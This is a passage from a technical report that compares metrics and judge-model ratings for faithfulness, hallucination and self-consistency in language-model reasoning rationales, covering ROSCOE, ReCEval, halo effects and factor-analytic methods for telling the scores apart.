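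The high headline results are the best values each group of metrics reached across error types. For example, the alignment group reached 0.919 on EntailmentBank, a set of science questions with step-by-step explanations. That figure comes from a repetition metric tested on rationales with a repeated step, so it is not evidence about faithfulness. The detailed results show whether each metric tracked the type of error it was designed to detect.

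### Results on artificially damaged rationales

The table gives Somers' D for EntailmentBank and for ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles. An asterisk marks a value that is not statistically significant.

| Metric | EntailmentBank: inserted step | EntailmentBank: negated step | ProofWriter: inserted step | ProofWriter: negated step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness-Step, general embeddings | 0.786 | 0.098* | 0.771 | 0.233 |
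| Faithfulness-Step, retrained embeddings | 0.392 | 0.538 | 0.763 | 0.726 |
| Hallucination, retrained embeddings | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Source-Consistency | 0.289 | 0.860 | 0.027 | 0.289 |
| Self-Consistency | 0.403 | 0.782 | 0.204 | 0.036 |

With a general-purpose embedding model, Faithfulness-Step responded strongly to unrelated material and weakly to negation. This is expected of a similarity score, since "the moon orbits the earth" and "the moon does not orbit the earth" are about the same things. Source-Consistency showed the opposite pattern. The two metrics therefore respond mainly to different faults, Faithfulness-Step to irrelevance and Source-Consistency to contradiction, and a source-faithful rationale has to avoid both.

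Golovneva and colleagues also retrained the embedding model to separate correct rationales from damaged ones. Faithfulness-Step then detected negation much better, but on EntailmentBank it got worse at detecting inserted steps. The training and test sets used different examples from the same datasets, damaged by the same rules, so the improvement may not carry over to errors that models make on their own.

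The nearly perfect results for Hallucination are misleading. Each undamaged rationale in this test was identical to its reference solution, so every step had a reference alignment of 1, which made the score exactly 1. Any change to the wording of a step lowered the score. The metric therefore also detected grammar mistakes almost perfectly, with a D of 0.998 or more on both datasets. It mostly failed to detect repeated and shuffled steps, because those steps still appear in the reference. These results show that the formula can detect departures from a known text, which is much easier than identifying hallucination.

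Self-Consistency was not properly tested here. The rules meant to damage coherency reordered the steps, but reordering doesn't create a contradiction, and the formula compares every pair of steps regardless of distance. On EntailmentBank, the metric's D for shuffled steps was only 0.129. Negation is closer to a proper test, and the metric did well on it with EntailmentBank but not with ProofWriter. On EQASC, a set of commonsense science questions, its D for a missing step was −0.713, so it usually scored the incomplete rationale higher, probably because a shorter rationale has fewer pairs of steps that could appear to conflict.

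### Results on errors that people marked

The experts' labels reflect real errors better, and the correlations are lower. Here Faithfulness-Step uses the retrained embeddings. The annotators used the label "logic" for contradictions and faulty deductions.

| Dataset | Faithfulness-Step and factuality | Source-Consistency and factuality | Self-Consistency and logic | Self-Consistency and redundancy |
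|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions on a passage) | 0.496 | 0.390 | 0.187* | 0.584 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.014* | 0.172 | 0.219 | 0.354* |
| ESNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.096* | 0.425 | 0.531 | 0.370 |
| COSMOS (everyday stories) | 0.149* | 0.285 | 0.192 | 0.417 |
| SemEVAL (everyday activities) | 0.189* | 0.206* | −0.091* | 0.372 |

Source-Consistency tracked its intended error most reliably, with significant but moderate values on four datasets. Faithfulness-Step tracked its intended error on only one, DROP. Its D for redundancy on DROP was −0.566, so rationales with redundant material tended to get higher faithfulness scores. Copying sentences from the passage raises alignment whether or not they help answer the question.

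Two examples show that a rationale's similarity to the source text can differ from how well the text supports it. In a GSM8K problem, Rory orders two sandwiches, two bags of chips and two cookies, but the rationale adds up the price of only one of each. It received one of the highest scores on a version of the faithfulness metric that also compares individual words, presumably because it reused the problem's items and prices. In a SemEVAL example, a story describes wrapping a tie for Father's Day, and the rationale correctly rejects the claim that the present was for Christmas "because it was Father's Day". It received a low Faithfulness-Step score of 0.635, although the annotators found no error.

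Self-Consistency was the least specific metric. On DROP, COSMOS and SemEVAL it tracked redundancy better than faulty logic. Golovneva and colleagues counted the error types with which each metric correlated strongly on at least one dataset. For Self-Consistency, the count was six of the seven types common enough to analyse. They present this as broad coverage, which is useful for finding bad rationales but is a weakness for someone who wants a separate measure of contradiction.

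The Hallucination score has a similar problem. It behaves like a measure of general quality, because a rationale that goes wrong in almost any way will differ from the reference solution. On GSM8K, using general embeddings, its D was 0.629 for hallucination, 0.630 for factuality, 0.644 for logic and 0.704 for commonsense errors. Its highest D was 0.846, for missing steps.

Some of this overlap may come from the rationales themselves, since one that skips a step may also reach a false conclusion. A metric that detects only the false conclusion would still correlate with missing steps. The hallucination results are especially uncertain because the annotators marked only two to nine hallucinated rationales per dataset. Small counts can also produce high values of D by chance. For example, Self-Consistency had a D of 0.980 for repetition on GSM8K, where only two rationales contained a repetition.

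Even a metric that works within one dataset needs a new threshold for another. For one of the similarity scores, a threshold of about 0.95 separated damaged from undamaged rationales on EntailmentBank, but would have flagged almost every rationale in EQASC, damaged or not.

### ReCEval and a harder test

*RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) replaced ROSCOE's long list of attributes with two. A rationale is *correct* if each step follows from the information available, and *informative* if each step helps to reach the answer.

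Their method first splits a step into premises and a conclusion. One correctness score is the probability, according to an NLI model, that the premises entail the conclusion. A conclusion that is merely neutral gets a low score, so this penalises unsupported additions as well as contradictions. A second score checks the conclusion $c_i$ against the source sentences $X$ and all earlier conclusions:

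$$1 - \max_{r \,\in\, X \cup \{c_1,\ldots,c_{i-1}\}} p(r, c_i).$$

ReCEval's inter-step correctness score is the lower of two numbers, one for contradictions with the source and one for contradictions with earlier conclusions. It therefore combines what ROSCOE scores separately as Source-Consistency and Self-Consistency.

Prasad and colleagues measure a step's informativeness by how much easier it makes it to predict the answer the rationale reached, whether or not that answer is correct. Trained language models estimate the probability of the answer given only the earlier steps, $g'$, and the probability when the new step is added, $g$. The gain is $\log g - \log g'$, so a step that raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.50 has a gain of 1 bit. Because these models are separate from the one that generated the rationale, a large gain doesn't show that the generating model relied on the step.

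Prasad and colleagues also tested ROSCOE on a harder version of EntailmentBank, in which they damaged the intermediate conclusions. They report the best metric from each group:

| Metrics | Hallucination | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE, alignment group (includes Faithfulness-Step) | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| ROSCOE, the two consistency scores | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| ReCEval, correctness | 0.89 | 0.88 |

This is probably the best evidence that ROSCOE's formulas distinguish between types of error. Alignment responded more to hallucination and the contradiction scores responded more to negation, even on errors that Golovneva and colleagues had not designed. ReCEval detected both types better, but its correctness score doesn't show which one is present. Its advantage was smaller on rationales written by models, where the correlation with people's ratings of overall quality rose from 0.28 to 0.36 on GSM8K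 and from 0.19 to 0.22 on DROP.

### Later tests

Li and colleagues applied ROSCOE to chatbot responses in 2025 and found that the scores could be noisy, required a step-by-step format and were highly sensitive to style. They used judge models instead.

Some of this sensitivity is easy to predict from the formulas. In the worked example, splitting step 3 into two sentences, each with the same source alignment of 0.55, lowers Faithfulness-Step from 0.80 to 0.7375 although the content has not changed. Splitting also affects Self-Consistency, which compares steps with one another but not statements within a step. If rationale C puts "12 − 5 = 7, so 8 pens are left" in one sentence, the formula can't compare the 7 with the 8.

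When an NLI model checks every pair of steps for contradictions, longer rationales are more likely to be wrongly flagged. A rationale with 5 steps has 10 pairs to check, and one with 20 steps has 190. If the model wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of pairs, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% for the short rationale and 85% for the long one. Chains of thought from current reasoning models can be far longer than 20 steps.

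The Hallucination formula also needs a reference solution, which evaluators of open-ended responses rarely have. The Hallucination score is absent from the ROSCOE metrics that Li and colleagues list and from the nine that *ChartQA-X* (2025) uses to evaluate explanations of answers about charts. *ChartQA-X* combines its nine scores into one total, giving Faithfulness-Step a weight of 0.2 and Self-Consistency a weight of 0.1. Four scores based on similarity to the source make up 65% of the total. A rationale that certainly contradicts itself, but is otherwise perfect, could still score 0.90.

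The most recent test gave the least favourable results. Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, had five reasoning models write rationales about 8,600 claims from fact-checking datasets, then damaged the rationales to different degrees. Across the five models, Somers' D between the score and the amount of damage was 0.10 to 0.12 for ROSCOE's alignment group, 0.01 to 0.05 for its consistency scores, and about zero to 0.05 for ReCEval. These values aren't directly comparable with those from 2022, because here the metrics ranked degrees of damage instead of separating damaged from undamaged text. But the older metrics also did poorly against human judgements, with ROSCOE's average score reaching 0.21 on ProofWriter and staying below 0.10 on three other datasets.

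Nandi and colleagues propose a replacement, MarODE, which is a weighted sum of three parts. The coherence part simulates a random walk between steps, with probabilities based on their embeddings, and rewards moves between neighbouring steps. The quality part penalises redundancy and rewards progress in a consistent direction. The evidence part uses an NLI model to reward steps that the evidence entails and penalise those it contradicts. MarODE's D was 0.24 to 0.29 on the degraded rationales and 0.17 to 0.34 against human judgements, which is better than most of the alternatives but still modest. The evidence part is the closest of the three to source faithfulness and had a D of about 0.20 to 0.24 when used alone, but removing it raised the combined score's correlation with damage for three of the five models.

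## Ratings of every attribute by people and by judge models

People and judge models can score rationales in many formats, whereas ROSCOE needs a rationale to be a series of steps. But ratings are open to halo effects. The most relevant ratings come from Li and colleagues, who scored faithfulness, hallucination and self-consistency on the same rationales and then tested which scores predicted people's preferences. Their judge models had no access to the computation, so faithfulness here means source faithfulness. Hallucination means content that is not in the source, and self-consistency means internal consistency.

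### How Li and colleagues collected the scores

Li and colleagues started from two public datasets in which people had compared two chatbots' responses to the same question and picked the better one. Chatbot Arena users can ask anything, so the researchers had GPT-4o pick out the mathematical and logical questions, which left 1,367. From MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, they kept 80 on general and mathematical reasoning.

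Three judge models scored the rationales on all twelve attributes. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash used a scale from 0 to 1. OLMo 2 32B used a scale from 0 to 10 because its scores were more reliable in whole numbers. Three of the paper's authors also scored a random sample, and the human score for each attribute is the mean of their three.

### Which scores predicted preference

Li and colleagues then trained a model to predict people's choices from the twelve scores. They used LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. They ranked the attributes with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the attributes using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

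Imagine revealing the attributes to the model one at a time and noting how far each one moves the prediction. The movement depends on what the model already knows, so the Shapley value of attribute $j$ averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(B_{\pi,j}\cup\{j\}) - v(B_{\pi,j})\big].$$

$K$ is the number of attributes, $B_{\pi,j}$ is the set of attributes revealed before $j$ in order $\pi$, and $v(B)$ is the prediction from the attributes in $B$. An attribute's overall importance is the average of its absolute values across all examples.

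The table shows where the three attributes placed among the five most important in each setting. A dash means outside the top five.

| Dataset | Source of scores | Faithfulness | Hallucination | Self-consistency | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4o | – | – | – | Plausibility |
| Chatbot Arena | Gemini | – | – | – | Correctness |
| Chatbot Arena | OLMo | 3rd | – | – | Correctness |
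| Chatbot Arena | People | – | – | – | Completeness |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4o | – | – | – | Plausibility |
| MT-Bench | Gemini | – | – | – | Completeness |
| MT-Bench | OLMo | – | – | – | Completeness |
| MT-Bench | People | – | – | 2nd | Correctness |

Li and colleagues name correctness, plausibility and completeness as the leading predictors. Correctness is in all eight top-five lists, completeness in seven and plausibility in five. Informativeness is also in seven, although in two of them higher informativeness lowered the predicted preference.

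A low SHAP ranking does not establish that people care little about hallucination when scores overlap. Suppose the model starts at a 50% chance that people will prefer a rationale. Adding either its correctness score or its faithfulness score raises the chance by 24 points, but the two scores always agree, so adding the second changes nothing. Conciseness adds 16 points on its own. SHAP averages over the orders in which scores can be added, and whichever of the overlapping pair comes first gets all 24 points, so each averages 12 and ranks below conciseness. A trained set of trees can divide the credit even less evenly. Each branch uses one attribute, and when two are nearly interchangeable, small accidents in the training data determine which one is used and credited. Faithfulness could therefore miss the top five either because it is irrelevant to preference or because it nearly duplicates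 correctness.

The direction of some effects suggests that this happened. On MT-Bench, higher source consistency lowered the predicted preference with both OLMo's scores and the human ones. People probably don't like a rationale less for agreeing with the question. With twelve overlapping scores and 80 questions, the negative effect is more likely due to chance, or to other attributes already accounting for the benefit of source consistency.

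A score that barely varies also gets little credit. In *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, Marinov (2025) had the small model Llama 3.1 8B rate explanations of fact-checking verdicts for faithfulness. Its average rating was 4.75 out of 5 when the verdict was right and 4.88 when it was wrong. Scores this close to the maximum have little variation for later analysis to use.

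Preference is also an imperfect target. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues compared the preferences of people and 32 language models. They found that people are less sensitive to errors and favour responses that support their own stance. If people overlook a hallucination, even a perfectly accurate hallucination score will not predict which response they prefer.

### Separate Elo ratings

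Li and colleagues also ranked the chatbots on each attribute separately using Elo ratings, which award more points for beating a stronger opponent. A chatbot won a match on an attribute if its response had the higher average score from the three judge models.

The rankings mostly agreed with the ranking from people's overall choices, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-v1 took the top three places on both datasets. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked above GPT-4 on self-consistency and arithmetic accuracy on MT-Bench, and Claude-v1 did badly on repetition on both datasets.

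The chatbots' order changes for some attributes, which is evidence that the scores don't all repeat one general impression. The self-consistency result is weak evidence of this, because an Elo match ignores the margin, so a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 0.9. If two strong chatbots both score near 1.0 on most of the 80 questions, tiny differences or a few bad answers decide their order. GPT-3.5-Turbo's lead on arithmetic could come from the same few answers. The general agreement between rankings is also weak evidence that the scores are redundant, since a stronger chatbot may do better on several distinct attributes.

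### A rationale that only restates the question

One example in the paper's appendix shows the difference between the scores more clearly than the rankings do. The question gives equations relating $x$, $y$ and $z$, and asks for $x - y$ in terms of $z$. People preferred the response of a chatbot that worked through some algebra and reached a wrong answer, $2z$, to that of a chatbot that only repeated the question.

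GPT-4o gave the repeated question 1.0 for hallucination (1.0 means none), self-consistency, source consistency, repetition, grammar and conciseness. It gave 0.2 for plausibility, 0.1 for faithfulness, informativeness and completeness, and 0 for correctness and arithmetic accuracy.

A rationale with no steps scores high on both measures by definition, because it adds nothing to the source and cannot contradict itself. Evaluators who rank models on these two scores alone would therefore reward a model for not answering. They can avoid this by also reporting completeness, or by marking both scores "not applicable" when a response makes no claims.

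The low score for faithfulness is harder to justify. Everything in a repeated question is supported by the question, so it should score 1.0 under the strict definition of source faithfulness. GPT-4o's stated reason was that the rationale provides no computation or explanation, which is a complaint about completeness. Under the rubric in *Play Favorites* (2025), annotators rate how much of the information in an output is contained in the input or the retrieved passages, or can easily be inferred from them. That rubric would give a different result, because all the information in a repeated question is in the input.

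The gap between 0.1 and 1.0 shows that GPT-4o can score faithfulness and hallucination differently, but not that it was measuring faithfulness to the source. It may have separated the two only by treating faithfulness as how much the rationale contributes to the answer.

By contrast, GPT-4o gave the preferred rationale 1.0 on all twelve attributes, including correctness, because the judge missed the algebra mistake. A strict evaluator would have lowered faithfulness as well as correctness, since a false step does not follow from the question. When a judge misses one mistake, several scores stay high together, which raises the correlation between them even without a halo effect.

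### Twelve scores from one prompt

Li and colleagues asked each judge model for all twelve scores at once, with a sentence or two justifying each. Faithfulness came first in the prompt, hallucination second and self-consistency sixth. Language models write their output in sequence, so a judge that follows this order has already written its faithfulness score when it scores hallucination.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4 scored summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single output. The earlier scores biased the later ones towards them, enough to make the judgements worse. In a second experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on coherence depended on whether it scored coherence first, second, third or fourth.

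A judge could also score hallucination in the wrong direction. The prompt makes 1.0 the best score for every attribute, but it defines hallucination as whether the rationale introduces information that is not in the source, so a "yes" should get a low score. GPT-4o handled this correctly in the algebra example. If a judge reversed the scale at random in 10% of rationales, those scores would partly cancel the other 90%, and the correlation between hallucination and faithfulness would fall to at most 0.9 − 0.1 = 80% of its proper value. Anchoring raises the correlation and these mistakes lower it, so even a published correlation from this prompt would be hard to interpret.

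The human scores avoid the second problem only if the annotators kept the scale in mind. The annotators had also designed the study, and the paper does not measure how well they agreed, which Li and colleagues acknowledge and leave to future work. Averaging hides disagreement, because scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 have the same mean as three scores of 0.5.

People show halo effects too. Sunkavalli measured them in judge models and trained human markers on two sets of school essays. On the first set, the median halo correlation for the judge models was 0.19, while the two human markers had correlations of 0.36 and 0.47. On the second set, the median for the judge models was 0.37, and the human markers had 0.53 and 0.59. These estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. When Sunkavalli analysed the human markers without the judge models, their correlations fell to between 0.00 and 0.26. The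 results give no reason to assume that human sub-scores are less affected by halo effects than those of judge models.

### One question at a time

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judge models compare 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes, with a separate call for each attribute. The attributes included groundedness (roughly source faithfulness), hallucination rate and internal consistency. The responses were of many kinds, not only rationales. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, and a comparison counted only if the judge named the same response both times.

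| Attribute | Same answer in both orders | Judges agree, if they prefer the same response overall | Judges agree, if they prefer different responses | Better response on this attribute is also the reference choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 31.3% | 90.1% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 30.7% | 88.8% | 89.2% | 55.1% |
| Internal consistency | 25.2% | 79.1% | 59.6% | 73.8% |

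The reference choice comes from people, another model or a benchmark, depending on the dataset. For hallucination, the better response is the one with less of it.

The two middle columns are probably the best available sign of how much each attribute depends on an overall impression. Judges who disagreed about which response was better agreed about which one hallucinated more as often as judges who shared a preference. For internal consistency, judges' agreement was almost 20 points lower when their preferences differed, which made it the lowest of all 87 attributes and not far above the 50% expected by chance. Judges may be inferring consistency from which response they like, or they may prefer different responses because they disagree about consistency.

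Groundedness and hallucination rate also differ in how often they match the reference choice, although their definitions suggest they should be near-opposites. The more grounded response was the reference choice 70.0% of the time, but the less hallucinated one was only 55.1% of the time. This comparison is less reliable, because judges gave stable answers on under a third of pairs for each attribute, and these may not be the same pairs. Without the filter, judges agreed about 77% of the time on both attributes and overall preference, so the high agreement on attributes applies to clear cases.

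Cao and colleagues also predicted each judge's own overall choices from its 87 comparisons. Hallucination rate had more than twice the weight of the average attribute, while internal consistency and groundedness had slightly less than average weight. As with SHAP, overlap between attributes affects these weights, so they don't show how much each attribute matters on its own.

### Correlations between ratings

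The obvious test would be to correlate the three scores across rationales, but neither Li and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues report correlations between attributes. Li and colleagues chose SHAP over correlation analysis because it can capture interactions between attributes. Their appendix plots each attribute's scores separately, so it can't show whether two of them rise together. No study seems to have published all three correlations for one set of rationales.

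The closest results cover other attributes. *XAI-Arena* (2026) had a language model rate explanations of AI systems' decisions on eight dimensions, which did not include hallucination or self-consistency. Faithfulness correlated closely with transparency, and clarity, simplicity and interpretability correlated strongly with one another, while usefulness for taking action correlated less with the others. This suggests that a judge model's ratings can form several clusters.

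People's ratings can overlap even more. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) collected 2,004 ratings of explanations that describe what would have changed a system's decision. One component accounted for 74.1% of the variance in participants' ratings on five dimensions, so the study averaged the five into one quality score. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), ratings of feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust all rose with overall satisfaction.

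*Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025) allows a direct comparison because people and language models rated statements on the same dimensions. The table gives each dimension's correlation with the truthfulness rating.

| Dimension | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Informativeness | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.40 |
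| Unbiasedness | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Completeness | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The study interprets the models' higher correlations as a sign of robust judgement. A halo effect would produce the same pattern, and so would random variation in people's ratings, which would weaken the correlations between them. The low correlation for comprehensibility shows, however, that the models did not give every dimension the same score.

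### How well raters agree on each attribute

Noise weakens correlations, so a modest correlation between two human ratings is evidence that they measure separate attributes only if people can rate each attribute reliably. Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Agreement about source support can be mediocre even among trained annotators. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026), three graduate students checked 359 claims from a Llama model's explanations of its estimates of patients' symptom severity. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.424 on whether the patient's words supported a claim and 0.575 on whether the model had drawn the right inference. It was 0.038 on whether the model had judged the severity correctly, and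 the researchers dropped that question.

Agreement is higher on narrower questions. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for faithful reasoning, asks annotators which position a piece of reasoning takes and whether it contains a flaw. Kappa between people was 0.921 for the position and 0.700 for flaws, and kappa between people and the judge model was almost the same. *RFEval* bases its consistency measure mainly on the position question. *Play Favorites* also found that judge models' scores correlated better with people's on dimensions where people agreed with one another.

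Raters can agree strongly on a score even when its name is unclear. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) used people and a judge model to rate whether models' reasoning about image questions matched their final answers. The reasoning was rated as matching in 70.8% of examples by people, who agreed strongly with each other, and in 65.3% by the judge model. The paper calls this label "faithfulness" in some places and "consistency" in others. Under this report's definitions it is internal consistency, because the raters compared the reasoning with the answer and did not test what had produced the answer. If "faithfulness" in this study correlates with "self-consistency" in another, the two scores could be measures of the same thing.

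### One label for each failure

Some evaluators give each faulty response a single label instead of scoring it on every attribute. The categories then look separate because no response can be in two of them. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows how much information single labels hide.

Beesetty had twelve models solve school mathematics problems in eleven languages and collected 1,546 failures. Another model looked for evidence of each type of failure separately. The two main types were *compositional collapse*, where a response identifies a required part of the problem but then drops or misapplies it, and *reasoning drift*, where the early steps are right but a later error carries into the remaining steps. A program then checked the types in a fixed order and assigned each failure the first type that fit.

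The inspector found evidence of more than one type in 775 of the failures (50.1%), nearly always collapse together with drift, so the order of the tests decided the label for these failures. Collapse accounted for 26.4% to 76.4% of all failures across the six possible orders. Testing for drift before collapse changed the most common type of failure in eleven of the twelve models.

A single label would cause an even bigger problem for faithfulness, hallucination and self-consistency than for these types. If the source is consistent, every rationale that contradicts itself also contains an unsupported step. Suppose all of 100 faulty rationales contain an unsupported step and 30 of them also contradict themselves. An accurate classifier that tests for self-contradiction first will label 30% as self-contradiction and 70% as hallucination. If it tests for hallucination first, it will label 100%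 as hallucination and none as self-contradiction. Separate yes-or-no scores would give 100% hallucination and 30% self-contradiction in either order.

Separate scores still need a precise question. Native speakers agreed with Beesetty's inspector on whether answers were correct (kappa 0.932), but hardly at all on whether a failure was a collapse (kappa 0.093). A second group of native speakers labelled the same responses and agreed with the first group much more closely, with a kappa of 0.659 on the cases both groups could decide, so the low agreement with the inspector may not mean that collapse is too vague to measure.

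Beesetty then gave the inspector model the people's instructions, which had a narrower definition, an example and a single yes-or-no question. Its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the same 106 responses. The people may have agreed partly because they all saw the same example, and the experiment doesn't show which change to the prompt mattered. But the model stayed the same, so most of its earlier disagreement with people came from how Beesetty had asked the question.

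## Correlations and factor analysis of the scores

Even with the three correlations that Li and colleagues left out, readers would still have to work out whether the scores held three pieces of information or one. Statisticians have standard calculations for this, which researchers have recently applied to judge models' scores for other attributes. Those studies' methods are therefore more useful here than their results.

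### What three correlations can show

Put each score on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the three have a total variance of 3. *Principal component analysis* replaces the scores with weighted sums of them, called components, and chooses the first component to capture as much variance as possible. If every pair of scores has the same positive correlation, $r$, the first component weights them equally and its variance is

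$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{z_1+z_2+z_3}{\sqrt{3}}\right) = \frac{3+6r}{3} = 1+2r.$$

This is the first *eigenvalue* of the correlation table. The other two eigenvalues are both $1-r$.

| Correlation between every pair | Eigenvalues | Share of variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 1.6, 0.7, 0.7 | 53% |
| 0.6 | 2.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 73% |
| 0.95 | 2.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 97% |

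If every pair of the three scores had a correlation of 0.95, a single number would capture almost all of their variance. At a correlation of 0.3, the first component would explain 53% of the variance, only 20 percentage points more than if the scores were uncorrelated.

Different patterns of correlation can give the first component the same share of the variance. Suppose faithfulness and hallucination (scored so that higher is better) correlate at 0.9, and each correlates at 0.2 with self-consistency. The three components then hold 66%, 31% and 3% of the variance, and there are in effect only two scores, because faithfulness and hallucination measure nearly the same thing. If all three scores correlated at 0.49 instead, the first component would also hold 66%, but the second and third would hold 17% each.

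Factor analysis goes further and proposes a cause. In a one-factor model, each score depends on the factor to a degree called its *loading*, $\lambda$, and the correlation between two scores is the product of their loadings. With three scores there are three correlations and three unknown loadings, so the loadings follow directly:

$$\lambda_1 = \sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}}.$$

In the example above, faithfulness and hallucination have loadings of 0.95 and self-consistency has a loading of 0.21. The model reproduces all three correlations exactly, even though self-consistency has little to do with the factor. It would fit almost any three positive correlations equally well; the exceptions would need a loading above 1, which is impossible. The model has no *degrees of freedom*, meaning that no correlations are left over to test it, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the three scores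 measure one thing.

### Measuring each attribute in several ways

Campbell and Fiske's solution was the *multitrait-multimethod* design, which measures every attribute with at least two methods. If people and a judge model both score the three attributes, there are six scores and 15 correlations. A one-factor model has only six loadings, which leaves nine degrees of freedom, so it can now fail to fit the data.

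The design also helps to separate a halo effect from real overlap. The table gives invented correlations for three situations.

| Pair of scores | Distinct attributes | Halo in each rater | One real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same attribute, different raters | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Different attributes, same rater | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Different attributes, different raters | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

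An evaluator with one judge model sees only the middle row, where 0.80 and 0.70 look much the same, and needs the other rows to distinguish them. If people's faithfulness scores predict both the judge model's faithfulness scores and its self-consistency scores well, and equally well, the raters are detecting something the attributes share. If the judge model's scores agree with one another but not with people's, that agreement more likely comes from the judge.

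*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) recommends this design for scores of generated text, treating each rater as a method. It applies the framework to summarisation and finds that human ratings did not clearly distinguish some of the supposedly separate qualities.

Using several judge models may not provide several methods, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine judges erred on the same items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The number of independent judges that would be worth as much is

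$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2,$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. About half of these unanimous errors came from labelling something a contradiction when it was not. That is a particular problem for self-consistency, since several judge models could agree about a contradiction that isn't there.

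Human ratings, a judge model and a formula based on an NLI model would be a better set of methods for measuring source faithfulness, hallucination and internal consistency. These methods use only the text, so measuring process faithfulness would require others.

### What noise does to a correlation

A simple formula gives the amount by which random error weakens a correlation. A score's *reliability* is the share of its variance that does not come from random error. If the errors in two scores are independent, then

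$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2},$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.31. Even two measures of exactly the same thing could not correlate above 0.39.

An evaluator who knows the reliabilities of two scores can estimate their true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. However, it is difficult to choose the right estimate of reliability. Scoring the same responses twice catches only errors that change between runs. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 16 judge models for repeatability and for bias towards the response in a particular position. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 and a severe position bias. Qwen chose the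 response in one position in about 69% of comparisons, although every pair appeared in both orders.

Correcting for noise with a reliability of 0.95 would barely change the correlation and would not remove the bias. If the judge favoured the same position on every attribute, the bias would also raise the correlation between the scores. The formula does not cover this case because it assumes independent errors. The observed correlation between two scores from one judge can therefore be too low because of noise or too high because of shared errors, and usually both are present.

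### Five criteria that nearly became one

The best-known evidence of collapse comes from Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. They used four judge models on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini and two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and QwQ-32B. Each judge compared a model's response with one from a fixed baseline model. In a single output, it gave a verdict on each of five criteria and then an overall verdict, and each verdict became a score from 1 to 5.

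The criteria were correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, so the two criteria in each of those pairs gave nearly the same ranking. If three scores all correlated at 0.93, the first principal component would account for 95% of their variance.

Faithfulness, hallucination and self-consistency were not among the criteria, so 0.93 does not estimate how closely those three correlate. Correctness is the closest criterion, but in the rubric it also includes following the user's instructions on style and formatting. The rubric also states that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. Some of the overlap was therefore in the instructions, even though the judge was also instructed not to mix the criteria.

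Feuer and colleagues supplement the correlations with three measures. *Cronbach's alpha* tests whether the scores on one criterion agree across questions. For $n$ questions with scores $X_1,\ldots,X_n$,

$$\alpha = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(X_j)}{\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_j X_j\right)}\right).$$

Alpha was about 0.90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style. Alpha rises with the number of questions, so it can be this high even when the questions are weakly correlated. For example, 500 questions of equal variance with an average correlation of 0.02 give an alpha of 0.91. Alpha also cannot detect a halo effect, since a judge who gave each response the same overall grade on every criterion could still have a high alpha on each.

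The *cross-loading ratio* is a criterion's loading on its own factor divided by its largest loading on any other factor. A criterion that loads 0.9 on its own factor and at most 0.6 on any other has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio near 1 means that the criterion loads almost as strongly on another factor as on its own. Feuer and colleagues found that, for most judges, criteria had high loadings on the wrong factors.

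The *heterotrait-monotrait ratio*, or HTMT, compares correlations between criteria with correlations within them:

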